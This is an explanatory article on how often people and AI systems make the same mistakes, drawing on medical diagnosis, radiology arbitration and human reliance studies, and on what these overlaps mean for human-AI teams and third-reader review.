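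The best error consistency scores have risen since 2020, when they were near zero on some tests, but they will eventually have to fall as models overtake people. That fall is no cause for concern for a team. If a model recognises 95% of silhouettes, it and a person can both be wrong in at most 5% of cases. A model that matched people's 72% accuracy and had an error consistency of 0.5 would make more human-like mistakes, but it would be a much worse partner because it and the person would both be wrong in about 18% of cases.

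### Doctors and language models

The largest comparison of experts and language models is in medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted about 40,000 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed its five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

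Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models missed it in 34% to 54%. When a model missed it, a physician had listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician missed it, a model had listed it 31% to 51% of the time. These ranges are consistent only if the 30% and the 51% both belong to the strongest model, which allows a rough estimate of how often a physician and a model both miss the diagnosis.

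| | Strongest model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Model missed the diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
| Physician missed it | 49% | 49% |
| Both missed it | about 24% | about 34% |
| Both would miss it if errors were independent | 17% | 26% |
| Error consistency | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Error consistency of about 0.3 is in the middle of the range for people and image-recognition models. Someone who always knew whether to trust the physician's list or the model's would reduce the strongest model's misses from 34% to 24%. The physician could correct a smaller share of the strongest model's misses (30%) than of the weakest model's (38%), probably because the cases a better model still gets wrong are harder for everyone. These models are old, and current ones miss fewer diagnoses, so the joint error is probably lower. Physicians may also correct a smaller share of the remaining misses.

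A group of physicians is a stronger partner for a model than a single physician. The combined list of five physicians missed the diagnosis in only 22% of cases, and a model listed it in 17% to 32% of those cases. Both missed it in about 15% to 18% of all cases.

When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did when both were wrong. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so when a physician and a model both get a case wrong, they often disagree.

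An editorial board had approved all these cases and may have preferred instructive ones, and the physicians chose which to attempt. Zöller and colleagues think this may explain why the physicians had a higher error rate than in ordinary practice. An easier set of cases would have fewer joint errors.

### Pairs of AI systems

There is far more evidence about how often AI systems share mistakes with each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they gave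 the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions. The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting, but a good exam question often includes one that looks right, and people would fall for it too. Tempting wrong options can't easily explain why some pairs of models overlap much more than others. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company or with the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

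Using CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy, Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem when one AI checks another, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the right answers, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The pattern remained after they adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

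Both trends come from comparing models only with each other, so they don't establish that AI mistakes are becoming more like people's. Models could grow alike because their developers use similar training data and methods, without moving any closer to human judgement. The convolutional networks of 2020 already shared many errors with each other and few with people. The physicians and language models show a milder version of the same pattern. If it holds for current models, a person is a more independent check on an AI than a second AI is, and that advantage may be growing. Confirming this would require testing people and successive generations of models on the same questions.

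### When different mistakes make a better team

A low joint error rate shows how well a team could do if someone always knew whether to follow the person or the AI. A real team has to decide from the two answers and the confidence behind them, so it may make many more errors than the joint error rate suggests.

A simple statistical model shows how the value of a second opinion depends on both accuracy and overlap. Suppose each side forms an impression of a yes-or-no case that combines the truth with random error, and that the errors follow a bell curve. The AI alone is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two impressions is right 93.7% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, it is right 90.8% of the time, barely better than the AI alone. The person's impression deserves positive weight only if:

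r < d(person) / d(AI)

Here r is the correlation between the errors, and d is the strength of each side's signal relative to its random error. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to d = 0.84 and 90% to d = 1.28, so the correlation has to be below 0.66. A less accurate partner can therefore still help, but the larger the gap in accuracy, the less correlated the errors have to be.

The team also needs to know how much weight to give each side. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show that honest statements of confidence aren't enough to determine this. They consider yes-or-no questions and perfectly calibrated judges, meaning that when a judge gives an 80% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" 80% of the time. The team combines the judges' probabilities using a fixed rule, such as averaging them or following the more confident judge. The theorem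 states that any rule guaranteed to do at least as well as the least accurate judge must in effect always follow the same judge.

An invented set of 100 cases shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Cases | Person | AI | Right answer | More confident side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% sure of yes | 80% sure of yes | Yes | Right |
| 15 | 80% sure of yes | 60% sure of no | No | Wrong |
| 15 | 60% sure of no | 80% sure of yes | No | Wrong |
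| 10 | 60% sure of no | 60% sure of no | Yes | Wrong |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. The person is 80% sure of "yes" on 75 cases and right on 60 of them, and 60% sure of "no" on 25 cases and right on 15. The same is true of the AI. Each is right on 75 of the 100 cases, but a team that follows the more confident side is right on only 60. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. The person's 80% confidence is accurate across all 75 "yes" cases, but the person is wrong on all 15 of them where the AI disagrees.

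If the team had records of similar cases, it would know to answer "no" in every dispute and would get 90 of the 100 cases right. It could even learn that "yes" is correct whenever the person and the AI both lean towards "no", and get all 100 right. Its error rate would then be below the floor, because it would no longer be choosing between their two answers.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining judgements reliably helps, one of which is independence. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Independence is hard to find even among people. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three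 would be right 75.6% of the time, but the paper reports only 70.5% because their errors overlapped. A person and an AI reading the same scan may not make independent errors either.

The other condition is knowledge of how the two behave together, which the team can learn from cases with known answers. The team needs to find out which kinds of case each side handles better, and neither side's stated confidence can show this in advance. The one exception is complete certainty. A calibrated judge who is completely certain is right whatever the other thinks, so a team can safely let one member decide and the other overrule only when certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the 5% of errors could all fall on the cases where the two disagree. Most people are sometimes wrong when they feel certain, so even this rule needs checking against known answers.

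The theorem shows only that no rule for combining judgements is safe everywhere, not that combining them usually fails. Zöller and colleagues met the second condition by using a fifth of their cases to set how much weight physicians and each model should get, then tested the result on the rest. Combining one physician's list with one model's was more accurate than using either alone, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. Both sets of cases came from the same platform, so the weights carried over. A hospital with different patients or a newer model would have to set the weights again on its own cases.

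## When they disagree, who is right, and does a third reader find out?

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, their overall accuracies give a first estimate of which of them is right. Suppose the AI is right on a share a of cases and the person on a share h, and their errors are independent. The AI alone is then right on a(1 − h) of all cases, and the person alone on h(1 − a). The odds that the AI is right in a dispute are therefore:

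a(1 − h) / [h(1 − a)]

If the AI is right on 95% of cases and the person on 90%, and their errors are independent, only the AI is right on 9.5% of cases and only the person on 4.5%. The AI is therefore right in 68% of disputes, odds of about 2.1 to 1. The five-point gap in accuracy means that the person makes twice as many errors as the AI.

If the errors are not independent, the odds become (human error − J) / (AI error − J), where J is the share of cases that both get wrong. The table keeps the accuracies at 95% and 90% and changes only J.

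| Joint error | Disagreement rate | Disputes in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 67% |
| 0.5% (independent errors) | 14% | 68% |
| 3% | 9% | 78% |
| 5% (the person shares every AI error) | 5% | 100% |

For given error rates, the more mistakes the human and the AI share, the more often the more accurate side is right when they disagree. A shared mistake causes no disagreement, so each one reduces the number of disagreements in which each side is wrong by one. That reduction is proportionally larger for the side with fewer errors.

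The 68% also combines disputes where only the AI flags a woman with disputes where only the person does. Depending on how common the condition is, the AI can be right far more often in one kind than in the other. Suppose the AI and the person are each as accurate for women with cancer as for women without it, and 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. The AI alone flags about 455 women, of whom about 10 have cancer, so it is right in 2% of those disputes. The person alone flags 945 women, of whom about 5 have cancer, so the AI is right to clear 99.5% of them. Across all the disputes, the AI is still right 68% of the time. If half the women had cancer, it would be right in 68% of each kind. Even at 2%, the AI's flags may still deserve a third reader's attention, because a screening programme accepts many needless recalls for each cancer it finds.

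### Disputes that researchers have checked

Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, gave 17 radiologists in Singapore mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Each radiologist read the set without AI, then again a month later with the AI's heat maps and risk scores. Consultants agreed with the AI on 84.1% of readings and junior residents on 81.4%. Although these rates were similar, the AI was right more often when it disagreed with juniors (560 of 838 readings, or 67%) than when it disagreed with consultants (174 of 319, or 55%).

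The counts fit only the session in which the radiologists could see the AI's output, so these are final disagreements. In that session consultants were right on 83.9% of readings and juniors on 78.9%, and the counts imply 85.2% for the AI. If errors were independent, the formula predicts that the AI would be right in 52% of its disputes with consultants and 61% of those with juniors. It was right more often than that because its errors overlapped with theirs. Independent errors would also have produced disputes on 26% of the consultants' readings instead of 16%.

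Who flagged the scan made a large difference.

| | Consultants | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI flagged the scan | AI right in 157 of 236 (67%) | AI right in 502 of 683 (73%) |
| Only the radiologist flagged it | AI right in 17 of 83 (20%) | AI right in 58 of 155 (37%) |

The AI was right in most of its disputes because it caught cancers that radiologists had missed, and it was wrong in many others because it raised false alarms. That balance depends on the high share of cancers in the set. If only 1% of the women had cancer and the rates of missed cancers and false alarms stayed the same, the AI would be right in about 19% of disputes with consultants and 26% with juniors.

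Radiologists were right far more often in a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) had seven radiologists and a commercial AI look for fractures in 336 X-ray images from 48 children. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances. The radiologists were right in 76 of them (88%), where the AI had missed 52 fractures and raised 24 false alarms. In the other ten, the radiologists had missed three fractures and raised seven false alarms.

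The AI's developers had not trained it specifically on brittle bones, which can look unusual after repeated fractures. The 88% also reflects the judgement of a large majority, which is usually better than one person's. Individual radiologists were right on 76% of findings and the AI on 65%, so if their errors were independent, a single radiologist would be right in only about 63% of disagreements with the AI.

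The most one-sided result comes from Massachusetts General Hospital. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026) compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans, checking the presence, number, size, location and type of lung nodules (small spots that may be cancerous). The two differed on at least one detail in 546 scans (84%). A chest radiologist reviewed those scans and upheld the original report in all but two.

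A high disagreement rate is unsurprising when so many details have to match. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues classed 340 of the discrepancies as serious enough to affect the patient's care and 206 as minor. The line between the two was not firm. Solid nodules generally had to be at least 6 mm wide to count as serious, but the paper's examples of serious discrepancies include missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm.

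### How independent was the adjudicator?

In the Singapore study, biopsies confirmed the cancers, and biopsies or two years of follow-up confirmed that the other women were free of cancer, so the correct answers didn't depend on the opinions of the study's radiologists. The choice of cases could still favour the human readers over the AI, because Goh and colleagues left out cancers that a biopsy confirmed more than three months after the mammogram. Some of those may have been cancers that doctors overlooked at first and an AI could have caught.

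For the children's fractures, two senior paediatric radiologists set the reference answers by consensus. They had earlier X-rays and clinical details that the seven readers lacked, but they belonged to the same profession. If radiologists tend to misread a certain kind of healing fracture, these two would repeat the mistake and mark a correct answer from the AI as an error.

The lung-nodule adjudicator was the least independent. Digumarthy, one of the paper's three authors, saw both the original report and the AI's output. The radiologists who wrote the reports had also seen that output and could already have adopted anything they found convincing. The result therefore shows that an experienced colleague found nearly all the reports acceptable, not that a radiologist working alone would have reached the same findings. An endorsement rate of 544 out of 546 is also suspiciously high, given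 that the air-traffic controllers from Shannon rejected about a quarter of their own solutions.

Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a safer procedure in their study of neck fractures, *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*. Two radiologists labelled every scan independently. If they disagreed, a third labelled the scan without seeing their answers or the AI's, and the majority decided. The first two disagreed on 25 of the 328 scans in the final analysis. One was right on 12 of these, the other on 13, and the AI on 15. Even this procedure leaves out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers dropped five scans on which the three radiologists reached no majority.

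### Arbitration in British breast screening

Researchers use adjudication to establish which reader was right, but in practice arbitrators have to decide what happens to the patient, usually before anyone can know. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well arbitration works when an AI replaces one of the two human readers.

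Researchers took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and analysed 45,602 of them. Google's AI system could not process most of the others, for example because of breast implants. The human arm used the original decisions of the first and second readers, while in the AI arm the AI replaced the second reader. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the second arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

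Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, carried out 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms. Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous screening, then at the earlier readers' written opinions or, in the AI arm, the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks. Because the mammograms were old, the researchers knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months, and the pairs' decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

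Of the 723 cancers, the original screening found 352, 136 were interval cancers and 235 were next-round cancers. An interval cancer causes symptoms between a clear screening result and the next appointment, and a next-round cancer appears at the following screening, about three years later. In the table, the "before" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

| | Human arm, before → after arbitration | AI arm, before → after arbitration |
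|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

After arbitration, the AI arm was non-inferior to the human arm on both sensitivity and specificity, meaning any shortfall was smaller than a preset margin of five percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from 0.7 points worse to 3.2 points better. Sensitivity was low in both arms because half the cancers had not been found at the original screening.

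The AI halved the number of first and second readings, though the reduction falls to 46% after allowing for the women whose scans still need two human readers. But arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%) at the first centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%) at the second. The second centre already arbitrated scans that both readers wanted to recall, so it had many more arbitrations to begin with.

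Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that factor to their counts gives a reduction of about a third at each centre. At the first centre, the extra arbitrations would cancel out the saving only if each took about 18 times as long as a reading. However, some centres reserve arbitration for particular staff, so the work may fall on different people.

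### What happened to the early detections

The first reader or the AI had flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers before arbitration, but only 12 were still flagged afterwards. In the human arm, the number fell from 21 to 8. Arbitration therefore reduced the AI's apparent lead from 23 interval cancers to 4, and its lead on next-round cancers from 50 to 6.

The pairs overruled the AI's correct recall of 93 women with cancer. Thirteen had cancers found at the original screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of these women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of them. In 20 it had marked the cancer and other areas, and in four it had marked one cancer but missed another. In the remaining 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

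The AI was right to recall those 36 women, but it marked the wrong area. A pair who examined that area and found nothing suspicious had a good reason to overrule it. Some of these recalls were probably luck. The AI marked something on about 7% of healthy women's mammograms, and at that rate it would flag about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers by chance. If the mark must be in the right place, the AI's detection rate falls from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers, so the lead that arbitration removed was partly illusory.

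Earlier mammograms gave the pairs another reason to overrule the AI, which doesn't compare a scan with previous ones. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram available, compared with half of all the women whose scans went to arbitration in the AI arm. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said they thought the AI was unreliable when earlier images were available, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits).

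The pairs tended to dismiss faint signs whoever had noticed them, so prejudice against the AI doesn't fully explain the losses. In the human arm, they rejected 62% of the interval cancers that a reader had flagged, compared with 73% in the AI arm. The pairs knew which opinion was the AI's, so the study can't show how much that knowledge contributed to the difference between the arms.

Overruling the AI was also usually correct. The pairs cleared 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women the AI recalled. Including the 93 cancers, they rejected 2,400 AI recalls, of which 3.9% involved cancer, compared with about 20% of the women recalled after arbitration in the AI arm. Accepting every rejected recall would have found more cancers, but about 25 healthy women would have been recalled for each additional cancer found.

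Xi and Golden (2026), two Google employees, say in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the 93 overruled cancers show a need for research on building experts' trust and explaining the AI's results. Such research might have helped with the 44 women for whom the AI marked every known cancer correctly. For the 36 with wrongly placed marks, the AI would have to improve, since explaining a wrong mark more clearly would only have made it easier to reject.

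The same AI looked much better when researchers simulated arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly et al., 2026) estimated that replacing the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. With real people arbitrating, the AI arm found 356 cancers and the human arm 347, an increase of 2.6%. The two studies covered different women, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a simulation has to assume how arbitrators will respond to an AI, and the 93 overruled cancers show how much the result depends on that assumption.

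### Adding a review instead of replacing a reader

In the Aberdeen evaluation, GEMINI, the AI's flags only triggered an extra review, so they could lead to extra recalls but could not cancel one. Two or three senior readers from a pool of five carried out each review. They were instructed to recall women with subtle changes as well as clearly suspicious ones.

The senior readers found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found in routine screening, an increase of 10.4%. Seven were invasive and four were at an earlier stage, confined to the milk ducts. Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration, where a third human opinion did not lead to a recall. Their cancers were found only after a further review that included the AI's marks. The larger panel and its lower threshold for recall may also have helped, so the result can't be attributed to the marks alone.

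The extra reviews increased the number of recalls by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%. Of these reviews, 63% took half a minute or less. De Vries and colleagues also simulated a version in which the AI replaces the second reader when the AI and the first reader both clear a scan. Combined with the extra reviews, this would still detect the 11 additional cancers and would reduce human readings by 31% if one person handled each review, or 19% if three did.

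The panels saw no notable change from earlier mammograms in 54% of the cases they dismissed. There is reason to be cautious about those cases, because earlier images were especially common among the cancers that the London pairs overruled.

An AI can also influence decisions before a dispute arises. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which software sorted mammograms by risk into single or double reading and gave radiologists decision support. The trial covered 105,915 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, without a significant increase in false alarms. The software, the readers and the screening interval differed from those in London, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of timing.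 The trial does show that radiologists don't always dismiss an AI's findings.

### What a third reader can repair

If agreed answers stand and a third reader settles every dispute, the team error rate on yes-or-no questions is:

team error = J + D(1 − q)

Here J is the joint error rate, D is the disagreement rate, and q is the share of disputes that the third reader gets right. If the AI is 95% accurate, the person is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, J is 0.5% and D is 14%. A perfect third reader would reduce the team's error rate to 0.5%. One who is right in 80% of disputes would reduce it to 3.3%, compared with 5% for the AI alone. With one who is right in 60%, the team's error rate would be 6.1%, so the hospital would make fewer errors by following the AI every time. To improve on the AI alone, the third reader has to be right in more than 68% of disputes, which is the share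 the AI gets right.

A third reader's general accuracy is a poor guide to how well they settle disagreements, because disagreements tend to involve hard cases. In the neck-fracture study, the AI was right on 94% of the scans where the first two radiologists agreed, but on only 60% of the 25 where they didn't. A radiologist with an excellent overall record could have a similar drop. The third reader may also share the first reader's habits, in which case the third opinion mostly repeats the first.

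A third reader can't correct errors in cases they never see. In the AI arm in London, both the first reader and the AI cleared 247 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers, so no arbitrator saw their scans. The second centre arbitrates all recalls, which lets a panel correct false alarms on which both sides agree, but not catch cancers that both miss. Some of those cancers may have been invisible or not yet present at the time of the scan, in which case no reader could have found them.

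The cases that reach arbitration can be hard to sort. About 93% of the London arbitrations concerned women without cancer. The arbitrating pairs had to avoid recalling too readily, because arbitration is meant to reduce needless recalls, but they also had to recognise the occasional faint cancer after a run of false alarms.

### When the AI becomes the more accurate side

As AI systems improve, a disagreement is more likely to mean that the person is wrong. The table assumes that the person is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and that the AI's errors are independent of the person's. The last column gives the share of disputes a third reader must get right for the team to outperform its more accurate member.

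| AI's accuracy | Disagreement rate | AI right in disputes | Third reader must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 69% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 68% | 68% |
| 99% | 10.8% | 92% | 92% |

When the AI is right on 80% of cases, it is most likely the one that is wrong in a dispute, but when it is right on 99%, the person most likely is. A third reader adds most when the two sides are equally accurate, and can add little when one is much more accurate. Even when the AI is right on 99% of cases, though, disputes contain 90% of its errors, because the person gets 90% of those cases right. Reviewing disputes can therefore still be worthwhile if the AI's errors are serious and the reviewer is good enough to find them.

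AI is already well ahead of generalist doctors on some diagnostic tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and the doctors each started with a short description of a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% and generalist doctors in 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

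If MAI-DxO and the physician made errors independently, only MAI-DxO would be right on 53% of the difficult cases and only the physician on 6%, a ratio of about nine to one. Both would be wrong on another 11%. If they never chose the same wrong diagnosis, they would disagree on those cases too, bringing the disagreement rate to 70%. MAI-DxO would be right in 76% of the disagreements, the physician in 9% and neither in 15%.

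A third generalist would be a poor arbitrator for such cases. Working through them afresh, they would find the right diagnosis about 36% of the time, far below the 76% needed to improve on the AI. Recognising a correct diagnosis may be easier than producing one, so a doctor who saw both answers could do better. The physicians in the study also worked alone. As UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes, specialists or medical teams usually handle such cases, and the comparison didn't include them. The odds could be very different in a dispute between MAI-DxO and a specialist in the relevant field.

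The cases were also written simulations. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when a patient's file lacked an answer, the system supplying the information could generate one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, or 18%. MAI-DxO differed from the reference diagnosis on about 20% of the emergency cases. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, some of the AI's apparent mistakes could be errors in the reference diagnoses.

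## Do people give way to the AI at the right times?

In most disagreements between a person and an AI, the person settles the dispute by deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer, without a third reader. Researchers can track these decisions only in a person-first workflow, where the person answers before seeing the AI's answer.

### Two radiologists who switch equally often

Suppose two radiologists, Anna and Ben, each read 400 yes-or-no scans and then see the AI's answers. Each agrees with the AI on 300 scans at first, and 270 of those answers are right. On the other 100, the AI is right 60 times and the radiologist 40 times. Anna and Ben keep all the answers that matched the AI's, and each switches to the AI's answer on 50 of the disputed scans.

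| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (60 scans): switched / held firm | 45 / 15 | 30 / 30 |
| Radiologist was right (40 scans): switched / held firm | 5 / 35 | 20 / 20 |
| Agreement fraction | 350/400 = 87.5% | 350/400 = 87.5% |
| Switch fraction | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 45/60 = 75% | 30/60 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 35/40 = 87.5% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Right after an initial disagreement | 80% | 50% |
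| Right on all 400 scans | 87.5% | 80% |

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, or 100% minus the final disagreement rate. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Anna and Ben score the same on both measures, and most of their agreement fraction comes from the 300 scans on which they already agreed with the AI. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue that these two measures are not enough to judge how an AI affects people's decisions. In their four medical studies, agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the highest value on their index of the AI's influence was 0.27.

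The next two measures require a reference standard. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched in disagreements where the AI was right, and relative self-reliance is how often the person held firm in disagreements where they were right themselves. Anna does better than Ben on both. She ends up right on 87.5% of all scans, compared with 82.5% for the AI alone and 77.5% for her own first answers, so she and the AI achieve complementarity. Ben also improves on his first answers, but he would have done better by following the AI every time.

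Someone who switches without any sense of who is right will switch equally often in both groups of disagreements. Their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance then add up to 100%, as Ben's do, while Anna's add up to 162.5%.

Real people can be closer to Ben than to Anna. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan made yes-or-no predictions about strangers, first alone and then with advice from AIs that were each right 70% of the time. People's first answers were right 64% of the time. With a single AI adviser, people predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year had a relative AI reliance of 59% and a relative self-reliance of 49%, meaning they switched in 59% of disagreements when the AI was right and 51% when it was wrong. When predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, they switched 36% of the time when the AI was right and 27%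 when it was wrong. For whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again, the switching rates were 42% and 44%, so people gave way slightly more often to wrong advice than to right.

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the AI. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |AI's answer − first answer|

If a radiologist measures a nodule at 10 mm, the AI measures it at 14 mm and the radiologist settles on 11 mm, the weight of advice is 0.25. The radiologist moved 1 mm of the 4 mm towards the AI's figure. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it. On yes-or-no questions only 0 and 1 are possible, so the average over all initial disagreements equals the switch fraction, which is 0.5 for both Anna and Ben.

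The formula measures only the size of the change, so a radiologist who moved away from the AI, from 10 mm to 9 mm, would also score 0.25. Campagner and colleagues list a second formula that divides the remaining gap between the final answer and the advice by the original gap. It gives 0.75 for the radiologist who moved closer and 1.25 for the one who moved away. Neither formula measures whether the move was a good idea, which depends on the nodule's true width.

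### What each level of adherence allows

Schoeffer and colleagues work out which final accuracies are possible for a given AI accuracy and a given level of adherence, the share of the AI's answers that the person follows. Their method doesn't use first answers, so it also suits concurrent workflows. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it and overriding a right answer always spoils it. Therefore:

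final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

The table gives the possible range for an AI that is right on 70% of cases, along with the accuracy to expect from someone who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

| AI answers followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected without telling good advice from bad | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
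| 40% | 10% | 46% | 70% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

On a graph with adherence along the bottom and final accuracy up the side, the possible results fill a tilted rectangle. The top corner is at 70% adherence because the AI is right 70% of the time, and a perfect score requires the person to follow all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones. The expected accuracy of someone who can't tell good advice from bad falls on a straight line that cuts the rectangle in half.

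The more accurate the AI is, the less often a person can override it and still do better than it does alone. To have any chance of beating an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person must follow more than 40% of its answers. That threshold rises to 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and to 98% for one that is right 99% of the time. A person who overrides the 99% accurate AI on 3% of cases is certain to do worse than the AI alone.

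The straight line shows how a change to the software can raise accuracy without helping anyone judge the advice. Suppose a new explanation leads people to follow 90% of the AI's answers instead of 70%, though they still can't tell which are right. Their expected accuracy rises from 58% to 66% because most of the advice they now accept is correct. Even if they followed every answer, their expected accuracy would only reach 70%, the same as the AI's.

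To detect this, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate a quality score that runs from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible at a given adherence, to 1, for the highest. In the example, the score stays at 0.3 because (58 − 40)/60 and (66 − 60)/20 both equal 0.3. However, the score doesn't measure judgement alone. At 50% adherence, the possible accuracies run from 20% to 80%, and someone switching at random would score 0.5.

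The range of possible final accuracy depends on the AI's accuracy but not on the person's. Knowing the person's first answers can narrow it. Anna and Ben each follow an AI with 82.5% accuracy on 87.5% of scans, so their final accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. But they never override the AI when it agrees with their first answer, and 30 of those shared answers are wrong, so neither can exceed 90%.

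*Beyond Recommender* (2024) illustrates how hard it is to improve people's judgement rather than just make them accept the AI's advice more or less often. When the AI played devil's advocate, people accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. When it made direct recommendations, the opposite happened. When it acted as an analyst, supporting the decision without directly recommending an answer, people made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but only when the AI's performance was low.

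Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, and researchers have not agreed on a common measure, so these counts are only a rough guide to what would help a radiologist.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. A person deciding whether to switch to the AI's answer can at best judge how likely it is to be right, so a sensible decision will sometimes turn out to be wrong. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance count those decisions as mistakes.

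Suppose 60 of Anna and Ben's disputed scans are sharp and 40 are blurred. The AI is right on 48 of the sharp scans and 12 of the blurred ones, and nothing else about a scan helps to predict who is right. The best rule is to follow the AI on sharp scans and ignore it on blurred ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right answers. A radiologist who always followed this rule would have a relative AI reliance of 80% and a relative self-reliance of 70%. By the usual definition, they would have relied on the AI too much on 12 scans and too little on another 12, even though no better rule was available.

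The usual definition also treats all mistakes alike, so following the AI when it had a 49% chance of being right counts as much as following it when it had a 5% chance. According to Guo and colleagues, the definition also leads to contradictions. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, people seem to follow the AI too rarely. Yet in several experiments with this result, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as following the AI too often.

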